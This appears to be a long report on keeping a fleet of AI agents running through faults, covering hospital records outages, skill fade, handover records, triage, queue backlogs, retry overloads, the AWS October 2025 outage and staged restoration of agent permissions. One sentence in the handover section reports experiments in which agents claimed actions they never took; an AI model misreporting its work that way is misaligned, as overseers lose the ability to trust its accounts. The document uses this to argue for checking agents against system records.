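NATS defended the decision to stop everything, arguing that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so a full stop that brought in an engineer was the safest choice. The panel still thought the system should have been able to set the bad plan aside. A fleet of agents could set aside a single case that makes an agent fail, and pause if several cases in a row do the same.

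### Hospitals without their electronic records

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of losing software in the middle of urgent work. In November 2017, a records system serving three Swedish emergency departments was down for 96 hours, half of them planned for an upgrade and half not. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, were already surveying staff about their workload when it happened. All three departments wrote their notes on paper, but they differed in how they kept track of patients and in the extra staff they brought in:

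| Hospital | Tool for tracking patients | Extra staff | Median stay before and after the outage | Median stay during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared spreadsheet | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, only for triage | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

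The number of patients arriving hardly changed. The number of patients per bed more than doubled at Norrköping, from 0.71 to 1.59, but did not rise significantly at the other two departments. At Motala, where patients moved at close to the normal speed, the share of staff ratings that indicated a high workload still rose from 23% to 41%. Norrköping was too busy to collect any ratings.

Motala may have coped so well because it used a whiteboard and had one doctor decide whom to treat first. But it was also the smallest of the three hospitals, and staff could see most of the department at a glance. With so few hospitals and no random assignment, Wretborn and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The hospitals' staff had also used the backup routines recently and had known about the planned part of the outage for a month, so an unprepared hospital might do worse.

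Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, checked the paper drug charts of 47 patients after a London critical care unit lost its software without warning. They found 26 medication errors and one unrecorded allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. Without an equivalent count from an ordinary day, we can't attribute all of these errors to the outage.

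In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly involved a records outage. Almost half of these concerned laboratory orders and results, and about 15% concerned medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. Problems with identifying patients and passing on clinical information were common. The small total is a poor measure of how often outages cause harm, because busy staff may not file reports and the reporting software may also be down.

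People may not follow written procedures even when they exist. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff members at an English hospital whose pathology system had been down for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mainly on informal workarounds. It recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed strongly about how close it had come to a serious incident. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains why this is hard to judge. Copying by hand produces more errors, and without electronic checks, each one is harder to notice.

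On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues had already been scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48.

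External scans can show that a service stopped responding, but not what happened to patients. A hospital may have kept working on paper, or its internal systems may have kept running. The American Hospital Association said on the day of the outage that the effects ranged from almost none to delays, diversions and cancellations (*CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*, 2024).

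Estimates of the harm from outages vary widely. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients who had surgery during downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. Cyberattacks do much more damage. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies, one of which estimated that deaths among hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% during downtime caused by an attack. Such attacks can disable telephones, laboratories and door locks as well as records, and *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that the average downtime after a successful attack is more than 24 days. For a fleet operator, losing only the agents is closer to the downtime in the surgery comparison, while losing the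 login service, and with it the staff's own access to records, is closer to a cyberattack.

### Skills that fade

All these people had done the work by hand or still did some of it. After several years of reliable agents, an operator may have few such people left.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer do the work well. The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the work takes more skill. Operators of the best automated systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

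Bainbridge also noted that a person taking over needs to understand what is happening at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who takes over an agent's task has not had that time to prepare.

The AI evidence closest to Bainbridge's case comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and the centres had used the software for only a few months. However, the study was observational, and patients or workloads may have changed between the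 two periods.

Randomised experiments can rule out such differences, but most have studied people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, improved practice scores by 127% and caused almost none of the later loss.

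In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse without it than those who had never had one, and they gave up more often. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to lose a skill, so the effect looks more like a loss of patience, which would also matter to someone facing a long queue of unfamiliar tasks.

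Other results are more encouraging. In *Learning not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then tested everyone without it. Those who had used the tool improved more, by 0.40 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.31 in another, and were still ahead a day later. Seeing a good AI-written letter without being able to edit it helped just as much, so the benefit probably came from having an example. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had mostly survived years of automation. Thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had suffered more.

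None of these experiments tested office staff who took work back from agents after years of leaving it to them. They suggest that people keep the skills they continue to use, and can learn from watching good work, but lose the skills for tasks they hand over completely. A reviewer who approves payments sees many examples but may never trace an invoice from start to finish.

An operator can counter this by leaving some whole tasks to people. If each of the 20 reviewers did one 15-minute task a day, the work would take five hours of staff time, or $200 a day at $40 an hour. The team's utilisation would rise from 75% to about 78%, which would hardly lengthen the queue. The operator would also learn how long the tasks really take people. If they take 20 minutes instead of 15, the team's capacity in a full pause is 60 tasks an hour instead of 80.

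### What a handover has to contain

A person can lose those five minutes just finding out what the agent was doing. The handover record should make that unnecessary. Suppose an agent was interrupted while paying a supplier, after taking the money from the company's account:

| The record states | Example |
|---|---|
| What was asked | Pay invoice 4417, for $2,000, to the supplier named on it |
| What was done | Debited the company's account at 9:52 a.m.; has not credited the supplier |
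| What is uncertain | The supplier's account number came from a data feed that may be wrong |
| What is irreversible | An email has told the supplier to expect the money; a credit to a wrong account may be impossible to recover |
| The deadline | 4 p.m. today, because the supplier needs the money for wages |

The first entry should quote the original request, not the agent's summary of it, since the agent may have misunderstood it. It also needs an unmistakable identifier, such as the invoice number. Confusion over which patient a result belonged to was a common problem in Larsen and colleagues' reports, and two suppliers with similar names could cause the same problem here.

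The second entry has to come from the systems the agent used, such as the bank's list of payments. In Lia and Dipta's experiments, agents often reported actions they had never taken. If the bank's list and the agent's account disagree, the record should show both.

The third entry is the one an agent is least likely to fill in well, because the agent may not know that its information is bad. Software can help by listing the source of each important fact. Once staff suspect the feed, they can mark every handover that relies on it, including those from agents that reported no doubts.

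The fourth entry lists what the agent has already done that nobody can undo and the next step that would be hard to reverse, so the person knows where to be careful. The last entry needs a reason as well as a time, because "4 p.m." might be a legal deadline or just the end of someone's working day.

The software around the agent has to write this record while the work goes on, because a failed model can't summarise the work afterwards. Staff also need to be able to open the records when the login service or the agents' control panel is down. Like the flight data, the records go out of date. A customer may cancel an order an hour after the agent stopped, so each record should show when the software last updated it, and the person should check anything that could have changed since.

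People taking over should record what they do in the same format, because someone will have to enter those actions into the agents' systems later. A simple way to test a record is to give it to someone who has never seen the task and ask what they would do next. If they have to open several other systems to answer, the record is incomplete.

### Deciding what to do first

With room for 80 tasks an hour, the order of the tasks matters more than the pace. The order should depend on how much harm each hour of delay would do. The size of a payment or the importance of a customer is a poor guide to that harm.

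| Order | Kind of task | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is growing now | A payment to a wrong account that the bank can still stop | Give it to a person at once |
| 2 | Serious harm after a deadline today | Medicine that a hospital ward needs by evening | Start early enough to finish in time |
| 3 | Cost rises steadily with delay | An invoice with a daily late fee | Do those that save most per hour of work |
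| 4 | Waiting does little harm | Routine matching of invoices to orders | Hold it for the agents |
| 5 | Too late to be useful | A request to change a flight that has left | Refuse it and tell the customer |

For the third kind, queueing theory's rule is to divide the cost of an hour's delay by the hours of work each task needs, and do the task with the highest result first. Suppose one task costs $60 for every hour until it is finished and takes half an hour, while another costs $40 an hour and takes ten minutes. The first scores 60/0.5 = 120 and the second 40/(1/6) = 240. Doing the second first costs about $47 in total, compared with about $57 the other way round. The rule does not suit tasks with a deadline, where delay may cost nothing until 4 p.m. and then a great deal. For those, staff have to work backwards from the deadline to the latest safe starting time.

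Doctors made similar choices during the cyberattacks that Straw and colleagues reviewed. One cancer service ranked patients for scarce chemotherapy by whether an organ was about to fail and whether their pain was getting worse. The review also identified two groups at particular risk. People with a stroke or a major injury are urgent from the start because their outcome depends on treatment within minutes or hours. Others, including people with diabetes or cancer, rely on digital systems for continuing care and can decline quickly without that care. A triage list made on the first morning would rank many of these patients too low by the third day.

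The same change happens in the example fleet. Suppose 1% of tasks (60 an hour) are urgent, 9% (540 an hour) must be done the same day, and the rest can wait. Each hour, the 20 people can do all the urgent tasks and 20 of the same-day ones. If the agents return after two hours, 1,040 same-day tasks are waiting, which they can complete in about ten minutes at their usual rate. If the fault lasts eight hours, 4,160 same-day tasks have piled up and the day is nearly over. Somebody therefore has to sort the list again every hour or so. As soon as a quick repair looks unlikely, the operator should tell the customers whose tasks will not get done.

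Work that a company refuses may also go to someone else. In the studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed, emergency departments near hospitals under attack had more ambulance arrivals and longer waits. A company that refuses urgent requests should know where those customers will go and whether anyone there can help them.

### Reserve staff, cross-training and reduced service

If 2% of the fleet's tasks are urgent instead of 1%, 120 urgent tasks arrive each hour, 40 more than the 20 people can handle. The operator can employ more people, train staff from other departments to help, or accept that some urgent work will be late.

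Suppose a two-hour fault occurs once a month, always in working hours, so the extra people are needed for 24 hours a year. Ten reserve staff, each paid $40 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, cost $800,000 a year. The company could instead give 40 people from other departments two days of training a year and call on them during faults. They have less practice, so assume they take 30 minutes a task instead of 15.

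| Option | Cost a year | Extra tasks an hour | Extra tasks a year | Cost per extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reserve staff | $800,000 | 40 | 960 | About $830 |
| 40 cross-trained staff | $64,000 | 80 | 1,920 | About $33 |
| Reduced service | Little in advance | None | None | The harm from the delay |

The $64,000 consists of $25,600 for training and $38,400 in wages during the faults. Cross-training costs far less because the helpers spend most of the year on work the company needs anyway. But a shared fault may also reach their departments. If the login service has failed, the 40 helpers may be unable to sign in, or may have an emergency of their own. The operator can check for this on the dependency map and choose helpers from a department that shares as few dependencies as possible with the agents.

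Reserve staff make sense when a late task could lead to a death or a very large financial loss, and when the work takes too long to learn for occasional helpers to do it safely. Air traffic control seems to meet both conditions, yet NATS rejected the idea. It calculated that about 200 extra people, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could replace 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. The reserve would pay for itself if it prevented one failure costing £75 million to £100 million every seven to nine years. But it would have prevented only part of the cost, and the system had run for almost five years without causing a delay. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a reserve on this scale was not justified, but asked the company to look for smaller improvements.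 The airlines, which bore about £65 million of the cost, would see the comparison differently.

Reduced service can work well when an operator has prepared for it and demand is low. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m., while it had 1,936 inpatients. Staff could look up records in one separate program and issue urgent orders in another. They needed only 22 orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. The hospital chose the quietest hours and warned every department beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about an unexpected failure at noon. The design would still suit a fleet of agents, because most people need only to see the records and a few need a way to act on them.

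Reserve staff also have to keep their skills. When the panel asked about having more specialist engineers on site at all times, NATS put the cost at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year for 102 people. It added that the extra engineers might struggle to stay expert, because existing engineers learn the systems by working on projects, while the extra ones would mostly be waiting for something to break.

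## Clearing the backlog and restoring autonomy

Repairing a fault stops it from producing new exceptions, but the old ones still need answers. Staff may also have done some of the agents' work by hand without entering it in the agents' records, and after a silent fault some completed work may be wrong. Dealing with all of this and restoring the agents' permissions can take much longer than the repair.

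### How long the backlog takes to clear

In the example fleet, the two-hour fault left 2,200 exceptions waiting. If the agents resume normal work, the team has spare capacity to settle only 100 of these an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 22 hours. If the agents stay paused, no new exceptions arrive, and the team can settle 400 an hour and finish in 5.5 hours.

In general, a backlog of B cases takes

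T = B/(C − A)

hours to clear, where C is the number of cases the team can settle in an hour and A is the number of new ones. The operator can lower A by letting the agents do only part of their normal work:

| Share of normal work | New exceptions an hour | Time to clear the backlog | Agent actions postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5 hours | 33,000 |
| Half | 150 | 8.8 hours | 26,400 |
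| Three quarters | 225 | 12.6 hours | About 18,900 |
| All | 300 | 22 hours | None |

At half load, the backlog clears 13 hours sooner than at full load. But about one action in 20 leads to an exception, so the 33,000 actions postponed by a full pause will eventually produce 1,650 exceptions. Handling these with the team's spare capacity takes another 16.5 hours, which brings the total for a full pause back to 22 hours. A pause therefore saves review time only if some of the postponed work turns out to be unnecessary. Its main benefit is that people already waiting get answers sooner.

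Extra reviewers help much more after the burst than during it. Five more would raise the surplus from 100 cases an hour to 200 and halve the time needed to clear the backlog, to 11 hours.

The formula also shows how spare capacity affects recovery. If review stops completely for D hours and cases keep arriving, the time to catch up is DU/(1 − U), where U is the team's utilisation. A one-hour stoppage takes one hour to clear at 50% utilisation, three hours at 75% and 19 hours at 95%. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, makes the same point about software queues, where clearing an hour's backlog within an hour takes double the normal capacity.

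### Which cases to clear first

| Method | Effect in the example fleet | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | A new case waits 5.5 hours at first | Ordinary work queues behind the fault's cases |
| Newest first | New cases get answers almost at once, but the oldest wait nearly 24 hours | Old cases may miss their deadlines |
| By harm | The most costly delays end first | Somebody has to rank the cases, and may rank them wrongly |
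| Discarding expired cases | Every 100 removed saves an hour | An expired request may hide a half-finished action |
| One decision for a class | Up to 1,760 cases leave the queue together | The decision may not fit every case |

If the oldest exceptions are processed first, the 6,600 new ones that arrive during the 22 hours it takes to clear the backlog wait an average of two and three quarter hours because of a fault that is already over. Amazon's customers usually prefer to have fresh data processed first, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. Some of Amazon's systems therefore move old messages to a separate queue and work through it once the live queue has caught up. Processing the newest first is a poor rule for payments or medical orders, where an old request may be the most urgent.

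The class-wide decision saves the most time. The fault caused four fifths of the exceptions that arrived while it lasted, so it probably caused about 1,760 of the 2,200 waiting cases. If one decision settles those after reviewers check a sample, 440 ordinary cases remain. The team can clear them in 4.4 hours with every agent working, which is faster than pausing the whole fleet.

Discarding expired cases also takes little work. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against long backlogs in which a system processes requests that the sender has already abandoned. Before discarding a case, the operator should check whether the agent left anything half done, and tell the customer that nobody will act on the request. The operator can then process the remaining cases in order of harm, as in the manual triage during the fault.

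### Reconciling manual work with the records

Suppose the agents held 1,200 payments as drafts during the fault, while staff paid the 40 most urgent invoices by hand. If the agents then release every draft, the company pays 40 suppliers twice, at an average of $2,000 each. The keys that make an agent's own retries safe don't prevent this unless the staff's payments carried the same keys. Otherwise, the operator has to compare each draft with the staff's log and the bank's list before releasing it:

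| Staff log | Bank's list | What to do with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | No payment | Release it |
| Payment | Payment | Cancel it |
| Payment | No payment | Hold it until the bank says whether the money is on its way |
| No payment | Payment | Cancel it and find out who made the payment |

In the last row, an employee may have forgotten to record a payment, or an agent's payment may have gone through just before the pause. The comparison should use invoice numbers, since a company may owe the same supplier $2,000 on two separate invoices.

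A paused agent can also resume a task that a person has already finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a safeguard called epoch fencing. Each task carries a number that goes up whenever a different agent or person takes over, and the system that makes the final change rejects any request with an old number. This works even if nobody has told the agent that it lost the task.

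Overload can create duplicates too. Amazon's queue service gives a program a fixed time to process a message. If the program doesn't finish in time, the service treats it as crashed and gives the message to another. When everything is slow, healthy programs exceed the limit, and several may process the same message at once. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's teams make programs either report regularly that they are still working or stop when the time runs out.

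Operators can't count on agent products to do this work for them. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined public evidence on 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Resuming from a saved point fully restored the work in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in one of 15. Most of the reports were complaints on GitHub, which people file when something breaks, so these counts don't show how often recovery fails overall.

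That objection applies less to a gap in the products' features. None of the study's 38 systems built for practical use had a general way to undo an agent's actions in outside systems. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) separates internal state, which software can rebuild from records, from outside effects, which need a compensating action. Operators will probably have to write those actions for their own payment and order systems. Detailed logs had the best record in Hapuarchachi's study, with no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it.

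### When recovery causes a second overload

Some systems stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues described these metastable failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a surge or a brief outage, pushes a system past its capacity, and a second effect, often retries, keeps it there.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in a simulated server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Each client gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server was still stuck half an hour later when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

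The difference comes from how long a full queue takes to clear. At ten requests a second, a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server spends its time on requests whose senders have given up, and their retries refill the queue. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the answers arrive in time and the retries stop.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports. The failures included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers usually had to reduce the load to end them. The most common duration was four to ten hours, but companies seldom publish reports on brief incidents, so metastable failures in general may be shorter.

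Services that run language models can also fail this way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, ran three open models at 60% of capacity, with a 107-second surge to 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times. The surge left about 182 seconds of work waiting. With 40% of capacity free, clearing it should take 182/0.4 = 455 seconds by the drain formula. Without retries, service for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, returned after 480 to 540 seconds.

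With retries, none of the three models delivered any answers to the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Each call made four attempts, which raised the load from 60% to 240%. A smaller surge, to 1.5 times capacity, left a backlog of 54 seconds of work, within the two-minute limit. All three models recovered from it despite the retries.

Cancelling abandoned requests raised delivery to only 13–38% and never restored normal service. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced, a retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before it timed out. The experiments used one type of processor and artificial requests, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial provider. If clients waited longer before timing out, it would also take a larger backlog to start the same loop.

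Failover can cause a similar overload at the backup. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 connections moving to a backup provider at once. If the provider allows 15 requests a minute, it rejects most of their requests. When every rejected connection waits exactly two seconds, they all retry together, and in the benchmark's tests the backup became unusable. Even with perfect spacing, 100 requests would take nearly seven minutes at that limit.

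### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

A large part of AWS's outage in October 2025 came after engineers had repaired the original fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began in the Northern Virginia region late on 19 October, when two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other. A delayed copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, with no address in that region.

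| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the source of the outage |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system that manages physical servers recovers |
| 10:36 a.m. | The backlog of network settings clears |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers start to relax limits on requests |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's stated end of the event |
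| 4:05 a.m., 21 October | Staff restore the last affected clusters of Redshift, a data warehouse service |

The fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes. The rest of the recovery took almost 12 hours, or more than 25 for some Redshift customers.

AWS can start a customer's virtual machine only on a physical server with a current lease, a record that its management system has to keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timed-out attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues.

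New virtual machines could then start, but the system that distributes their network settings had a backlog of its own. Some machines went into service before their settings arrived and failed health checks. The checks alternated between failure and success, so AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off one of the automatic responses to failed checks, which brought the healthy capacity back into use. They waited until the virtual machine service had recovered before turning it on again at 2:09 p.m.

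Engineers also limited background jobs on Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, so that requests people were waiting on could go first. They then gradually eased the limits, and Lambda finished the background jobs by 2:15 p.m. Afterwards, AWS disabled the address-updating program worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against applying wrong addresses.

### Limiting the load during recovery

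Retries need a limit across the whole path of a request. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom is failing, one request at the top can become 3⁵ = 243 requests there. The article recommends retrying in only one layer. It also warns that circuit breakers can lengthen a recovery, and recommends an allowance of retries instead. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes an allowance that shrinks with each retry and is refilled by successful requests, so retries dwindle when nothing is succeeding. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* adds that each request needs a maximum number of retries or a time limit.

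A retry allowance protects the service but leaves some requests unanswered. When Zhang and Wang limited retries to 10% of first attempts, the service recovered on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-7B nearly half of the calls from the surge never received an answer. Attaching each retry to the request already in progress also restored the service, and every call got an answer, though some came late. This method suits an agent that can't finish its task without the answer. It requires every attempt at a call to carry the same identifier, and the service must not cancel the original request too soon. When the service cancelled requests immediately, there was nothing for retries to join and it did not recover, but it did recover when it waited ten seconds before cancelling.

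Random delays keep agents from all acting at the same time. If 1,000 paused agents restart and sign in within the same minute, the login service receives 1,000 requests in that minute. If each agent first waits a random time of up to 20 minutes, the service receives about 50 a minute. An agent should also wait longer after each failed attempt. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several model providers, recommends both kinds of delay for calls to language models. Delays spread requests over time but do not reduce their number, so they help only if the service can handle the total.

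Admission limits keep a queue short enough for answers to arrive while they are still useful. In the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, the smaller queue worked because the server could empty it before clients gave up. The same applies to human reviewers. If the example fleet's agents need an answer within 15 minutes and reviewers settle 400 cases an hour, the queue should hold no more than 100 cases. Agents whose cases don't fit should hold their tasks instead of asking again.

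Jarmak recommends reserving some capacity for live work and releasing the backlog at a controlled rate. The repaired service may fail again if the backlog returns too quickly, but the work may lose its value if it waits too long. Jarmak gives no standard share of capacity to reserve because the right one depends on the fleet.

### Look-back review after a silent fault

After a silent fault, much of the damage is in work that nobody has questioned. A look-back review checks the work agents completed while the fault went unnoticed. The review can cover far more work than the backlog because these faults can last for weeks. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, for example, lasted 30 days.

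The operator first has to establish when the fault began. The earliest known wrong result gives only the latest possible date. A supplier's record of changes may give a more accurate date, and saved copies of a data feed may show exactly when an entry changed. Otherwise, reviewers can check work from the middle of the possible period, then repeat the check in the earlier half if they find the fault or the later half if they don't. Five checks narrow 32 days to one.

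If the fault spoils 2% of results, reviewers need 149 cases per check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad result. At three minutes a case, five checks take about 37 hours of staff time. The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests, and even if all of those had produced wrong results, reviewers would have needed 373 cases per check for the same chance. Smaller checks could miss errors this rare, so it is sensible to start the review some time before the first known bad result.

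The next step is to list every action that used the faulty component. The list should also include later actions that relied on a wrong result, such as a delivery another agent arranged using a wrong address. Making this list requires logs that show the model version, tools and data source for each action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, recommends such records because they help people reconstruct what the agents did.

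Sometimes software can check the whole list. After the corrupted supplier feed, for example, it could compare the account numbers on all 1,200 payments from the two hours with those saved before the fault. Mistakes of judgement are harder to check. If a faulty model version ran in the example fleet for five eight-hour days, the agents would take 240,000 actions, and the 20 reviewers would need 15 weeks to read them all.

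Reviewers can instead check every high-stakes action and a random sample of the rest. If six of 300 sampled actions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Across 240,000 actions, that means about 1,800 to 10,300 mistakes, but only six of them are in the sample. To find others, reviewers look for something the six have in common, such as one type of customer, and search the list for it. They also need to keep sampling actions outside that group because, as Jarmak notes in a discussion of monitoring, only cases that nobody flagged can reveal what the flags missed.

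Corrections should begin with the mistakes that are still reversible. A bank may be able to recall yesterday's payment but not last month's. Each correction needs a unique key so that two reviewers don't both refund the same customer. If a mistake can't be reversed, the people affected still need to know about it, because they may have made decisions based on it.

This work competes with the backlog for the same reviewers. Checking 300 actions takes 15 hours of staff time, which would use all the team's spare capacity for three hours if the agents were working normally.

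### The test for restoring autonomy

Before the agents get their permissions back, four conditions should hold:

1. Engineers have identified the cause.
2. The repaired system handles the cases that failed before.
3. The backlog is below a set level, such as 100 cases in the example fleet.
4. Reviewers are answering new cases as quickly as on a normal day.

A fault that disappears on its own meets neither of the first two conditions and may return. AWS kept its address-updating program off even after the database had recovered. If engineers can't find the cause, the operator can let agents resume actions that staff can easily reverse and restore the rest later.

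To test the repair, engineers run the failed cases again with real payments and messages disabled. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so each case should run several times. The test also needs cases that worked before the fault, in case the repair has broken them.

The backlog and the waits need to be measured separately. Zhang and Wang counted a service as recovered when at least 98% of new calls succeeded on time in two consecutive minutes and the queue was nearly empty and not growing. They point out that a service can pass this test while earlier calls remain unanswered. In the example fleet, newest-first review would bring waits for new cases back to normal within minutes, while almost the whole backlog remained.

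The number of test cases limits how much a clean result can prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. So 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence. A useful approximation is that n has to be about 3/p:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
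|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the operator needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% limit. The operator has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because running trials only until the results look good would invalidate the calculation.

The formula requires independent trials, and trials that share an upstream component are not independent. Suppose the company's agents prepare 299 payments from one night's supplier feed and all are correct. This is good evidence about that night's feed but says little about tomorrow's. If the correlation between any two trials is ρ, n trials are worth roughly

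n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 299 trials count as about 75 and support only a failure rate under 3.9%. With ρ = 0.1, they count as about ten and support one under 26%. Running more trials on the same feed adds very little. Spreading them across several nights, servers, accounts and hours of the day reduces the correlation.

### Restoring permissions in stages

Test cases can't reproduce everything that happens in live work, so the operator should give autonomy back in steps. This is one possible schedule for the fleet that makes 600 supplier payments an hour, after engineers have repaired the corrupted feed:

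| Stage | What the agents may do | Minimum time | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All agents prepare drafts, and reviewers check 299 of them | 3 hours | None |
| 2 | 100 of the 1,000 agents make payments | 5 hours | 300 |
| 3 | 500 agents make payments | 8 hours, after another nightly update | 2,400 |
| 4 | All agents make payments, with extra checks | One week | All |

The 100 agents in the second stage should come from every group on the dependency map that uses the feed, so that no group goes untested. Agents that never used the feed don't have to wait for these stages. Jarmak advises widening authority for one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. For example, correct payments would not show that agents can safely change supplier records.

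Each stage should last longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake. If suppliers need a day to report a missing payment, five hours without a complaint prove little unless staff ask suppliers to confirm receipt. Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. For example, a series of short tests would have missed Anthropic's idle-session bug.

If results get worse, the agents should lose the added permissions automatically, but the trigger has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes wrong on a normal day. If a single wrong payment ended the second stage, there would be a 26% chance of a false alarm in 300 payments. With a limit of three wrong payments, the chance is under 1%. If the fault has returned and spoils 2% of payments, the fleet has a 94% chance of making three wrong payments within the five hours, and on average does so after two and a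 half hours.

The automatic step should return agents to preparing drafts, and only a person should move them up again.

### The cost of restoring too slowly

Restoring autonomy cautiously also costs money. If holding all payments costs $500 an hour, the first three stages cost $1,500, $2,250 and $2,000 in delay. By the end of the third, the agents have held back 6,900 payments worth $13.8 million, in addition to those from the incident. If one in 20 raises an exception, releasing them will send about 345 cases to the reviewers, who will need at least three and a half hours of spare capacity to handle them. A long restoration can therefore create a new backlog, and the hourly cost of delay may rise as more invoices become overdue.

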